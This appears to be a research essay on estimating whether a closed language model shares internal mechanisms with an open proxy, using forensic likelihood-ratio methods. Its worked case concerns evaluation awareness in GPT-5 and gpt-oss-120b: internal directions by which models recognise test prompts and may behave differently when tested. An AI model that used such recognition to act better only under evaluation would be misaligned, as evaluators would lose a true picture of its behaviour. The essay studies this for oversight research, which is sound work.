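Experience alone doesn't show forensic examiners how often they are wrong. PCAST describes a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million, because it knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. He had assumed that the bureau had found every mistake. Researchers who use proxies have even less feedback, since they rarely learn what the closed model's mechanism was.

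The same verdict can also rest on evidence of very different strength. Busey and Coon (2023), in *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, estimated likelihood ratios for 60 pairs of fingerprints from the spread of examiners' answers and the known truth about each pair. For one pair, 28 of 46 examiners using the traditional scale correctly concluded that the prints came from the same finger, which a court would hear as "identification", but the estimated ratio was only 7.7. For another pair, all 37 examiners reached the same conclusion, and the ratio was about 118,000.

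In a letter about the PCAST report, Morrison, Kaye and colleagues object to the report's procedure of declaring a match and then looking up the error rate, because the underlying measurements are nearly always continuous. With a threshold of 0.4 for attribution fidelity, scores of 0.41 and 0.80 would both count as a match and receive the same ratio. A better ratio would compare how common scores near 0.41 are among pairs of models that share the mechanism with how common they are among pairs that don't. But this requires many pairs, and a few dozen may support only a single threshold.

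### The blind calibration exercise

Researchers can measure their own error rates on open models by treating one of them as the closed target. This requires a judge, who knows only the proxy, and a keeper, who has access to the hidden model.

1. The judge writes down the claim, the alternative and the result in the weights that would count as a shared mechanism. For refusal, the judge might require that a linear map fitted on some prompts carries the proxy's refusal direction into the hidden model. Removing that direction must then reduce refusals of new prompts at least half as much as removing the hidden model's own refusal direction.
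2. The keeper chooses a model, removes its name and serves it through an interface as restricted as the real target's, with a hidden system prompt and either twenty log-probabilities or only text.
3. The judge collects evidence, then records a verdict and a likelihood ratio that can no longer be changed.
4. A third person, who hasn't seen the verdict, opens the weights and runs the test from the first step.
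5. After repeating this for all pairs, the group counts how often the judge declared a match when the mechanism was shared and when it was not.

Copying the interface takes care, because software for running open models returns more than an API does. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) studies what influences an AI agent's choice of action. Its main test needs the log-probability of a continuation that the researcher chooses, but some closed APIs return log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates. For GPT-4o mini, the study instead used a yes-or-no question about whether the context supported an action. Removing context that was not a valid basis for the action shifted the log-odds by an average of 3.69 where the open-model test had found a large invalid influence, and 2.98 where it had found a small one. This difference is in the predicted direction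 but modest. A judge who used the stronger original test on the hidden model would measure error rates for evidence they could not collect from the target.

Developers document the ancestry of many open models, but in the fourth step the group has to measure whether two models share a mechanism, and that measurement can be wrong. The group can first test the measurement on pairs with known answers. A copy of the proxy with rotated internal coordinates should pass, because only the coordinates differ. GPT-2 and Pythia should fail on the sentences about John and Mary, because earlier studies found that the two models use different circuits for them.

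The judge must not know how many of the pairs share a mechanism, or whether any candidate is right. PCAST criticises four firearms studies in which the gun that fired each bullet or cartridge was always among the candidates, so examiners could score perfectly by picking the closest match. The classifier that recognised models from lists of integers had the same advantage, since every test answer came from one of its 51 models. The keeper should therefore include hidden models unrelated to every candidate.

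Judges may also call a case inconclusive, but the error rate should exclude those cases. In an extreme example from PCAST, a method gives 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Its error rate is 1% across all tests but 100% across conclusive tests.

### Choosing pairs and fixing the threshold

The pairs should include the situations most likely to mislead the judge.

| Pair | Example | Mistake it can expose |
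|---|---|---|
| Siblings from one base model | Vicuna and Goat | Assuming that a component added to one sibling is in both |
| Base model and its chat version | Gemma 2 2B | Assuming that the same features respond to the same prompts |
| Teacher and student with separate weights | The quirk-trained models of Szablewski and colleagues and their students | Mistaking imitation for a shared mechanism |
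| Unrelated models with one tokenizer | GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 | Attributing an effect of the vocabulary to the mechanism |
| Unrelated models that give similar answers | GPT-2 and Pythia | Inferring a shared circuit from shared behaviour |

How two models are related doesn't settle whether they share mechanisms. Even similarity in behaviour doesn't closely follow model family. Chlenski and colleagues found slightly higher prediction fidelity between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o (0.852) than between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (0.838).

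The unrelated models also need to be about as capable as the target's real rivals. In the same experiments, Qwen 2.5 0.5B predicted every other model poorly, including the larger Qwen models. If most of the unrelated pairs contained a model that small, false matches would look rarer than they are.

The judge can use some of the pairs to choose a score and a threshold, but must then freeze both and measure the error rates on new, held-out pairs. Suppose the judge tries a score on five shared and five unshared pairs. There are 252 ways to divide ten pairs into two groups of five, so a useless score has a 2 in 252 chance of ranking one group entirely above the other. A judge who tries 20 independent useless scores has about a 15% chance of finding one that separates the groups perfectly. Chen's token-count rule, for example, did worse on new pairs than on the pairs used to develop it. Models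 from one family should all go into the same set, or the held-out pairs won't be new. If the judge adjusts the threshold after seeing the held-out results, the error rates must be measured again on another set of new pairs.

### Scoring the judge's ratios

Counting right and wrong verdicts doesn't reveal whether the judge's ratios are too large. Forensic scientists often check this with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define as

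Cllr = ½ [ mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over shared pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over unshared pairs ]

A perfect judge scores 0. One who always gives a ratio of 1 learns nothing from the evidence and scores 1.

Two hypothetical judges each assess 20 shared and 20 unshared pairs and get 18 of each right. The first gives a ratio of 9 when declaring a match and 1/9 otherwise. This fits the record, because the judge declares a match for 90% of shared pairs and 10% of unshared pairs, and 90% divided by 10% is 9. The second makes the same calls but gives ratios of 1,000 and 1/1,000.

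| | Cautious judge | Overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for a match | 9 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a right call | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Cost of a wrong call | 3.32 | 9.97 |
| Cllr | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The second judge is right 90% of the time but still scores no better than someone who ignores the evidence. Cllr is the sum of two parts. The first measures how poorly the judge separates the two kinds of pair, and it is 0.47 for both judges. The second measures how far the ratios are from the right size, and it is 0 for the first judge and 0.53 for the second. The second judge's ratios can be corrected without new evidence.

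No general standard exists for a good Cllr. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found values from 0.0002 to 0.98 in speaker recognition alone, depending heavily on the dataset. They warn that small samples make the measure unreliable. Cllr is therefore most useful for comparing judges or methods on the same pairs.

### What twenty pairs can show

Suppose the judge declares no match in any of 20 unrelated pairs. The observed false-match rate is zero, but the true rate, p, could be higher. The chance of no false matches in 20 pairs is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Even if the test never misses a shared mechanism, the data support a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.139, or about 7, for a declared match.

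The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of pairs and adds the terms from ENFSI's example of a verbal scale.

| Independent unrelated pairs, no false match | Upper limit on the false-match rate | Ratio supported if the test never misses | ENFSI's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 | weak support |
| 20 | 14% | 7.2 | weak support |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10 | moderate |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | moderate |
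| 299 | 1.0% | 100 | moderately strong |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 | strong |

As a rule of thumb, the ratio can't exceed a third of the number of pairs. A single false match in 20 raises the upper limit on the false-match rate to 22% and cuts the ratio to 4.6. The rate at which the test detects shared mechanisms is also uncertain. Even if it detected them in 20 out of 20 cases, the true rate could be as low as 86%, which would lower the ratio with no false matches from 7.2 to 6.2.

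These limits are cautious. *A method to convert traditional fingerprint ACE / ACE-V outputs* (Morrison, 2022) instead converts counts of examiners' conclusions into ratios with a beta-binomial model, which averages over the possible error rates. In a simple version that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, 20 out of 20 and 0 out of 20 give a ratio of 21, while the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives 41. The same data can yield 7, 21 or 41, mostly because of different assumptions about errors that nobody has observed. For a safety claim, the lowest figure is the easiest to defend. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review, concludes that existing research doesn't establish how best to present such ratios to lay readers, so a researcher should report the counts as well.

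### Why a family counts only once

All these figures assume that the pairs are independent. Four fine-tuned versions of one Llama model and five of one Qwen model make 20 unrelated pairs, but their results will tend to agree, because nearly all the pairs would share a refusal mechanism if the two base models happened to learn the same one, and nearly none would otherwise. In the worst case, the 20 pairs count as a single observation. One clean result is compatible with a false-match rate of up to 95%, which supports a ratio of 1.05.

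PCAST makes the same objection to firearms studies that got many comparisons from a few samples by comparing each sample with all the others. Chlenski and colleagues' 55 pairs have the same weakness because they come from only four families.

Twenty pairs with no family repeated would need 40 families, and it may be hard to find that many capable open ones. A researcher with fewer can report the number of families next to the number of pairs, then recalculate the ratio leaving out one family at a time. If the ratio depends on a single family, it is weak evidence about a target from outside the set. Even separately trained families aren't fully independent, because their developers use much of the same web text.

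### Smaller models and frontier targets

The main objection to the exercise is that the hidden models are smaller than Claude or GPT-6 Astra and were trained differently, so error rates measured on them may not hold for the real target. The researcher therefore has to ask whether the error rates transfer, as well as whether the original finding transfers from open to closed models.

One reply is to repeat the exercise at several model sizes and look for a trend. The hidden model should be larger than the proxy by about as much as the real target is, for example a 70-billion-parameter model judged from an 8-billion-parameter one. If the false-match rate stays level as both models grow, it is more plausible that it holds for a larger target. But a single outlier can make a trend misleading. A line through the four Qwen sizes would rise steeply because of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, even if the other three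 were equally good proxies. Training also matters. Chlenski and colleagues found that log-probabilities separated true from false prompts only in instruction-tuned models, so pairs of base models are a poor guide to a judge's performance on chat models.

The researcher can also allow a wider margin by recalculating the ratio with other plausible probabilities, as ENFSI recommends. If the false-match rate among frontier models were twice the 14% limit, the ratio would fall from 7.2 to 3.6. The rate could well be higher, because capable models give the same answers more often, whether or not they share a mechanism. The factor of two is a guess, since no formula gives the right margin.

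The best reply would be an audit in which a developer checks an outsider's prediction about a closed model. Carlini and colleagues set a precedent for simpler facts when they inferred the hidden sizes of five models and OpenAI confirmed them. They chose these models because they had advance permission for no others. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and a hidden size is not a mechanism. But two of the confirmed sizes stayed secret, which shows that a developer can check a prediction without making the answer public.

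An audit of a mechanism could work in the same way. An outsider can't name a direction in Claude's activations, but can supply a procedure for finding one. For introspective language, the procedure could be the contrast between two uses of "glint" that Dadfar applied to Llama. Dadfar could deposit a prediction that adding the resulting direction will raise Claude's count of introspective words by at least a stated amount, and Anthropic would only have to report whether it did. Anthropic should run the same test with directions from unrelated contrasts, because a rise would mean little if adding any direction at all produced one. Anthropic also has an interest in how the result looks, so before running the test it should commit to publishing the outcome.

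## Combining the evidence into one calibrated claim

Until a developer agrees to such an audit, a researcher has to combine several weaker observations into one judgement. The rule for doing this is simplest in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the basis on which Mortera and Dawid (2006), in *Probability and evidence*, weigh the two sides of a court case, multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio:

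odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR

A ratio of 7.2, the most that 20 clean pairs could support, raises odds of 0.25 to 1.8, a probability of 64%. The same ratio would bring a reader who thought the claim 2% likely to only 13%. The researcher should therefore report the starting probability along with the ratio, so that readers can substitute their own.

Converting odds back into a probability assumes that either the claim or the alternative is true. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* satisfies this assumption by defining the ratio against the claim being false. A narrower alternative, such as "another developer trained the target separately", leaves out distillation from the proxy, so the 64% would hold only if distillation had already been ruled out.

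### When ratios can be multiplied

For two observations, E₁ and E₂, the rule becomes

LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂ | E₁)

The last term is the ratio for E₂ among cases where E₁ has occurred. A researcher may replace it with the plain ratio for E₂ if the two observations are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that if the claim is true, knowing E₁ doesn't change the probability of E₂, and that the same holds if the alternative is true.

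Tokenizers and glitch tokens illustrate what goes wrong otherwise. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible targets, 100 share ancestry with the proxy.

| | Related to the proxy | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 |
| Same tokenizer as the proxy | 90 | 90 |
| Same tokenizer, and fails on the proxy's glitch tokens | 81 | 72 |

A model with a different tokenizer never fails on these strings, because it splits them into familiar pieces. Of the 153 targets in the table that match on both tokenizer and glitch tokens, 81 are related, or 53%. Multiplying the ratios for the two matches would overstate this. The tokenizer match has a ratio of 90% to 10%, or 9, and the glitch-token match, taken alone, has a ratio of 81% to 8%, or about 10. Their product is about 91, which would imply that a target with both matches is 91% likely to be related.

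Among models with the proxy's tokenizer, 90% of the related ones and 80% of the unrelated ones fail on the glitch tokens. Once the tokenizer match has been counted, the correct likelihood ratio for these failures is therefore 1.125. Nearly all of their apparent value came from being further evidence that the tokenizers match.

*Graphical probabilistic analysis of the combination of items of evidence*, a paper on forensic inference, distinguishes redundancy, as in this example, from two other kinds of dependence, synergy and directional change. In synergy, two observations are stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest. Mistral's having its own tokenizer is no evidence that Mistral Medium came from Llama 2, but it made the model's failure on Llama 2's glitch tokens stronger evidence of that origin. In a directional change, one observation reverses the meaning of another.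 GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 33 of 49 glitch tokens, which looks like support for shared training data but would be evidence against it if unrelated models with the same vocabulary usually agreed on 40.

### Many small ratios

The danger grows with the number of observations. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". The method uses records of how often each of 94 models gives each answer. It multiplies the probabilities of a target's answers under each model, as if the answers were independent, and picks the model with the highest product. With forty answers, it picked the right model 92.5% of the time.

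The method works well for choosing among candidates, but the product of its per-question ratios is a poor measure of the strength of evidence. For example, the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, fitted Qwen3 235B better than the next candidate by an average factor of about 10 per question. Over 96 questions, these factors multiply to 10⁹⁶. Parikh nevertheless concludes only that the two models answer alike, and warns that this does not prove that one derives from the other.

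The huge ratio compares Qwen3 with the runner-up as the exact source of the answers, but the source may be neither of them. The answers may also have a common cause that the calculation ignores. Writer's API billed 243 input tokens for a one-line question, so a hidden prompt may have influenced all 96 answers. When Parikh told other models to act as Ava, a made-up friendly assistant, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points. Renooij (2016) distinguishes whether a method that ignores dependencies picks the right hypothesis from how ignoring them affects the ratio and the final probability.

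### Drawing the dependencies

A drawing helps to find shared causes before multiplying anything. Dawid and Evett (1997) used a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop, to combine items of evidence in an imaginary criminal case. For a proxy and a target, five nodes are enough to catch the main mistakes:

| Node | Arrows come from | What an API user can observe |
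|---|---|---|
| Developer | none | The company's name and documents |
| Tokenizer | Developer | Token counts |
| Data | Developer | Which rare tokens the model knows |
| Weights | Developer, tokenizer, data | Log-probability signatures, if the API returns enough values |
| Behaviour | Weights | Answers, mistakes and the effects of deletions |

To check whether two observations are independent, the researcher traces the arrows back from each. If the paths meet at a node that could take either value whether or not the claim is true, the observations are probably dependent. In the invented example, token counts and glitch-token failures both trace back to the tokenizer, which unrelated models can share. The University of Dundee's *Serial evidence schemes* gives a forensic example in which two findings are dependent because both involve the same item.

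The developer node can lead a researcher to count the same evidence twice, a mistake that is easier to miss. Suppose a researcher starts with a high probability of common ancestry because OpenAI made both models, then raises it further because the tokenizers match. OpenAI has reused the vocabulary across several models, so two of its models would be likely to match whether or not they share weights. Once the developer is known, the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for common ancestry.

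Calculating exact ratios from a graph requires a probability for every combination of values at neighbouring nodes. Nobody has measured these probabilities for language models. Juchli's doctoral thesis, *Combining Evidence* (2016), noted that even in forensic science, little was known about reasoning from several items of evidence together, compared with reasoning from single items. Simpler safeguards will often be enough.

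One option is to group observations that share a cause and keep only one ratio from each group. In the invented example, keeping the tokenizer's ratio gives a probability of 50% and keeping the glitch tokens' ratio gives 53%, both close to the correct answer. The researcher should choose which observation to keep before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to keep the most favourable one. An observation that points the other way should still be reported, even if its group already has a ratio.

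Another safeguard is to calculate the result with and without the dependence and report the range. *Combining multiple pieces of evidence using a lower bound for the LR*, a forensic paper from 2018, goes further and reports a lower bound on the combined likelihood ratio. It argues that reporting separate ratios loses the information about how they depend on each other and leaves readers to combine them, which is difficult.

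### From ancestry to mechanism

Even a correct ratio for common ancestry does not apply directly to a claim about mechanisms. The researcher needs a further step, which averages over the two possible origins:

P(mechanism shared) = P(shared | ancestry) × P(ancestry) + P(shared | no ancestry) × P(no ancestry)

Suppose 60% of model pairs with a common ancestor share the mechanism in question and 35% of unrelated pairs do. If the researcher is 80% sure that the open and closed models have a common ancestor, the probability that they share the mechanism is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.55. If further tests raise the probability of a common ancestor to 99%, the probability of a shared mechanism rises to about 0.60.

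Raising the probability of ancestry from 80% to 99% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25. For a shared mechanism, the same evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, because a shared mechanism has probability 0.6 with ancestry and 0.35 without it. If those two probabilities were equal, proof of ancestry would not change how likely a shared mechanism is.

Both conditional probabilities depend on the behaviour. The evidence on fine-tuned Llama models suggests a value well above 0.6 for looking up an item in a list, which the models learned before they separated. For refusal, which developers usually add later, 0.6 may be too high. The "no ancestry" term can cover distillation, separate training by the same developer and separate training by different developers, and the researcher can split it into these cases when the differences matter.

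### gpt-oss-120b as a proxy for GPT-5

Evaluators worry that a model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Suppose a researcher shows gpt-oss-120b various prompts and asks whether each comes from a test. The researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, and strengthening this direction makes the model answer "yes" more often. The claim to assess is that GPT-5 has a matching direction with the same effect.

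GPT-5 here means gpt-5-2025-08-07. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, its reasoning effort defaults to medium, and a "minimal" setting uses few or no reasoning tokens. gpt-oss has only low, medium and high, which the user sets in the system prompt. Running both models at medium is the obvious choice, but they may still do different amounts of reasoning.

The two models may also receive different context. GPT-5 gave the correct date both times Parikh asked for it without a system prompt, though the bill covered only 11 input tokens. OpenAI or OpenRouter, which relayed the request, must have supplied the date. This could affect the behaviour under study, because a model given a 2026 date may be more likely to treat a prompt set in 2023 as a test. The researcher should give gpt-oss the date too.

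The table lists the evidence. The ratios are the author's own judgements, and none comes from a calibration exercise.

| Observation | State of the evidence | Author's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 garbles strings that are single tokens in gpt-oss | Found in 2025, with Claude 4 as the only control | At least 20 for a shared tokenizer; 1 for ancestry |
| The two models agree on 33 of 49 glitch tokens | No control model with the same vocabulary | 1 to 1.5 for ancestry |
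| OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods "similar" to o3's | The statement does not name GPT-5 | 1, since the developer is already known |
| gpt-oss was trained only on text, but GPT-5 also accepts images | A developer could add images later | 0.5 to 1 for ancestry |
| Shared wrong answers, as in Stemma | Possible with text alone | None until someone runs the test |
| Effects of deleting sentences | Possible by counting replies | None until someone runs the test |
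| Log-odds, last-layer size and signatures | Blocked, because GPT-5 returns no log-probabilities | 1 |
| Traces of the training order | Blocked, because OpenAI has not published the order of gpt-oss's data | 1 |

The missing log-probabilities rule out several of the more informative tests. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, even gpt-5-chat, a variant that doesn't reason, returns none. OpenAI would presumably withhold them whether or not GPT-5 resembled gpt-oss, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their absence is not evidence against a shared mechanism. Using GPT-5.1's log-probabilities instead would make GPT-5.1 a second proxy for GPT-5.

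*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate prompts from real conversations from those in three test collections, with an AUC above 0.7 in all six open models studied. Strengthening the probe's direction raised the models' tendency to mention that they were being tested by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Separately trained models therefore often have such a direction. However, one of the test collections consists of school mathematics problems, so the probe may partly respond to the subject or format of the prompts.

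In Olmo 3, the base model already had the separation, and later training hardly changed the direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the later versions). If GPT-5 and gpt-oss came from the same pretrained weights, both would probably have inherited the direction.

GPT-5's ordinary replies would reveal little about whether it represents a prompt as a test, because a model may do so and never mention it. In the six open models, at least 93.9% of replies showed no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote was below 0.19. The case therefore uses a direct yes-or-no question.

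### Which estimate matters most

The author estimates a 15% probability of common ancestry, with a range of 5% to 30%. OpenAI released the two models within days of each other, and sharing pretrained weights would have saved money. But OpenAI reported enough computing time to train gpt-oss from random weights, and it has not mentioned any shared starting point.

For the conditional terms, the author uses the earlier 0.6 and 0.35. The evidence from Olmo 3 favours a high value for related models, but long reinforcement learning after a split could have changed the direction's effect. For separately trained models, the six open models count in favour of a shared direction, while the directions that failed to carry over between Qwen and OLMo count against it. The result is

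0.6 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.39

The next table changes one estimate at a time and then all three together.

| Estimate | Range tried | Probability that GPT-5 shares the direction and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| P(ancestry) | 5% to 30% | 36% to 43% |
| P(shared given ancestry) | 40% to 80% | 36% to 42% |
| P(shared given no ancestry) | 15% to 60% | 22% to 60% |
| All three | as above | 16% to 66% |

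The estimate for separately trained models matters far more than the other two, because the open and closed models are probably unrelated. It is also the one that outsiders can improve, by taking pairs of open models with no common ancestor, looking for the direction in both, and counting how often it has the same effect.

An ancestry test would help less. Stemma's error rates on small open models imply a likelihood ratio of about 88 for a match. If that figure held here, a match would raise the probability of ancestry from 15% to 94%, and that of a shared mechanism from 39% to about 58%. The ratio is likely to be lower because GPT-5 and gpt-oss would be distant siblings. There may also be few wrong answers to choose from. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b gets 86% to 90% of MMLU questions right, and if it did as well in Stemma's format, 3,000 questions would yield only about 300 to 420 wrong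 answers. With a ratio of 5, a match would raise the probability of a shared mechanism only to 47%.

A more direct test is to find the sentence that most influences gpt-oss's answer to "Does this prompt come from a test?" and delete it from GPT-5's prompt. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 39% to 65%, while certainty about ancestry would raise it only to 60%. A failure with a likelihood ratio of one-third would lower it to 17%. No one appears to have published an attempt at this test on the two models.

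A ratio of 3 may even be too high, because two models can rely on the same sentence but represent it in different directions. The researcher should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the ancestry and deletion tests used the same exam questions, the models could match on both tests because both were familiar with those questions.

### How the answer changes with the claim

The same evidence gives very different probabilities for the six claims. The ranges are again the author's own.

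| Claim about GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b | Author's range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokenizer for ordinary text | 98% to 99.9% | Shared glitch tokens and OpenAI's reuse of the vocabulary |
| Same architecture | 1% to 5% | The number of layers, hidden size and experts would all have to match |
| Common ancestry | 5% to 30% | Same developer, but no disclosure and no test |
| A probe can tell test prompts from ordinary ones in both | 60% to 95% | All six open models had such a probe |
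| The matching direction has the same effect | 16% to 66% | The two-step calculation |
| Same circuit for recognising a test | 2% to 30% | Separately trained models can use different circuits, and no available test examines GPT-5's |

The tokenizer claim is the easiest to check further. Parikh was billed 11 tokens for a question to GPT-5, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o, but the chat format could account for the difference. Token counts for strings that different tokenizers split into different numbers of tokens would settle the claim for a few cents.

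A claim lower in the table can be more probable than one above it. GPT-5 probably contains information that distinguishes tests from conversations, because unrelated models do too, even though it probably does not share ancestry with gpt-oss. The lower limit of 60% comes from six successes in the six open models, which are compatible with a true rate as low as 61% if the models count as independent. If several came from one family, the limit should be lower.

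A researcher can also be right about a weaker claim and wrong about the one the safety argument needs. Designing a probe for OpenAI to try on GPT-5 requires only the fourth claim, but predicting that GPT-5 will fail to recognise a certain kind of test requires the claim that the models share a circuit. Passing the deletion test would not be enough to support that claim. Chlenski and colleagues recommend deletion for claims about which evidence a model uses, and warn that it may not suit claims about circuits.

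### Whether to use numbers at all

A sceptic could reasonably object that most of these numbers are guesses, and that "39%" looks like a measurement when nobody has measured it. Even the ratio from twenty clean pairs depended heavily on the starting assumptions, and there is less evidence in the GPT-5 case. Multiplying guesses does not make them more reliable, and a reader may remember the 39% but forget where it came from.

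On this view, the researcher should describe the strength of the evidence in words, using levels with stated requirements. "Weak support" might require that the two models share a developer and tokenizer. "Moderate support" might also require that the closed model passed a deletion test, and "strong support" might also require that its developer confirmed a prediction about its internals. Two researchers could then agree on the level without agreeing on a probability.

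However, verbal levels can hide large differences in the strength of evidence, as the fingerprint examiners' verdicts did. Levels are also hard to combine. On ENFSI's scale, ratios of 2 and 4 both count as weak support. Two independent observations with ratios of 2 each give a combined ratio of 4, which is still weak, but two with ratios of 4 each give 16, which is moderate. A researcher who recorded only "weak" for each observation could not tell these cases apart.

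Using numbers in the GPT-5 case also showed which estimate mattered most, which words would not have done. They showed that more work on ancestry would change little, and this would hold even if every number were somewhat wrong. Numbers also let others score the researcher later with a measure such as Cllr, which vague wording prevents.

The sceptic is right that a single figure is misleading. A range stated with its assumptions is harder to misread, and a verbal level can accompany it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) does something similar for the easier problem of tracing ancestry from published weights. The tool returns one of eight verdicts with a calibrated probability, and it abstains when the evidence is too weak. Bin Adil and Aamir have reference models to calibrate against. No such calibration exists yet for GPT-5's mechanisms, so an honest report has to describe its range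 as a judgement.

An assessment should also distinguish the strength of the evidence, which ENFSI's terms describe, from the probability that the claim is true. A claim can have "strong support" and still be improbable. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a probability of one in 100,000 to only about 1%.

### Wording the final claim

A claim about a closed model also needs an end date. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3 on 11 December 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are its most dependable sources of log-probabilities. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running, but most researchers will have to collect the models' replies before these dates. Researchers can check for shutdown dates automatically through an optional field in OpenAI's API.

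A claim about the old weights can remain true after the shutdown, but most outsiders can no longer test it, and it no longer describes a model people commonly use. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but applying the claim to that model requires new evidence.

For the case above, the statement in a report could read:

As of 18 November 2026, the author puts the probability at 15% to 65% that gpt-5-2025-08-07, used through OpenAI's API at medium reasoning effort, has an internal direction for recognising test prompts that matches the one found in gpt-oss-120b, and that strengthening it would make GPT-5 more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a prompt comes from a test. The claim does not imply that the two models use the same circuit. They have the same developer and almost certainly the same tokenizer, and six other open models can internally distinguish test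 prompts from ordinary ones. No log-probabilities, deletion results or information about common ancestry are available for GPT-5. The probability is a judgement, not a measured rate, and depends mainly on how often separately trained models share such a direction, which the author puts between 15% and 60%. If deleting the sentence that most influences gpt-oss-120b affected GPT-5 no more than deleting a control sentence, the range would fall to about 5% to 40%. If OpenAI tested the direction inside GPT-5, the result would replace this estimate. The claim expires on 11 December 2026, when OpenAI shuts down this version, or earlier if the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts change by more than chance would explain. It does not apply to GPT-6.1 Sol.
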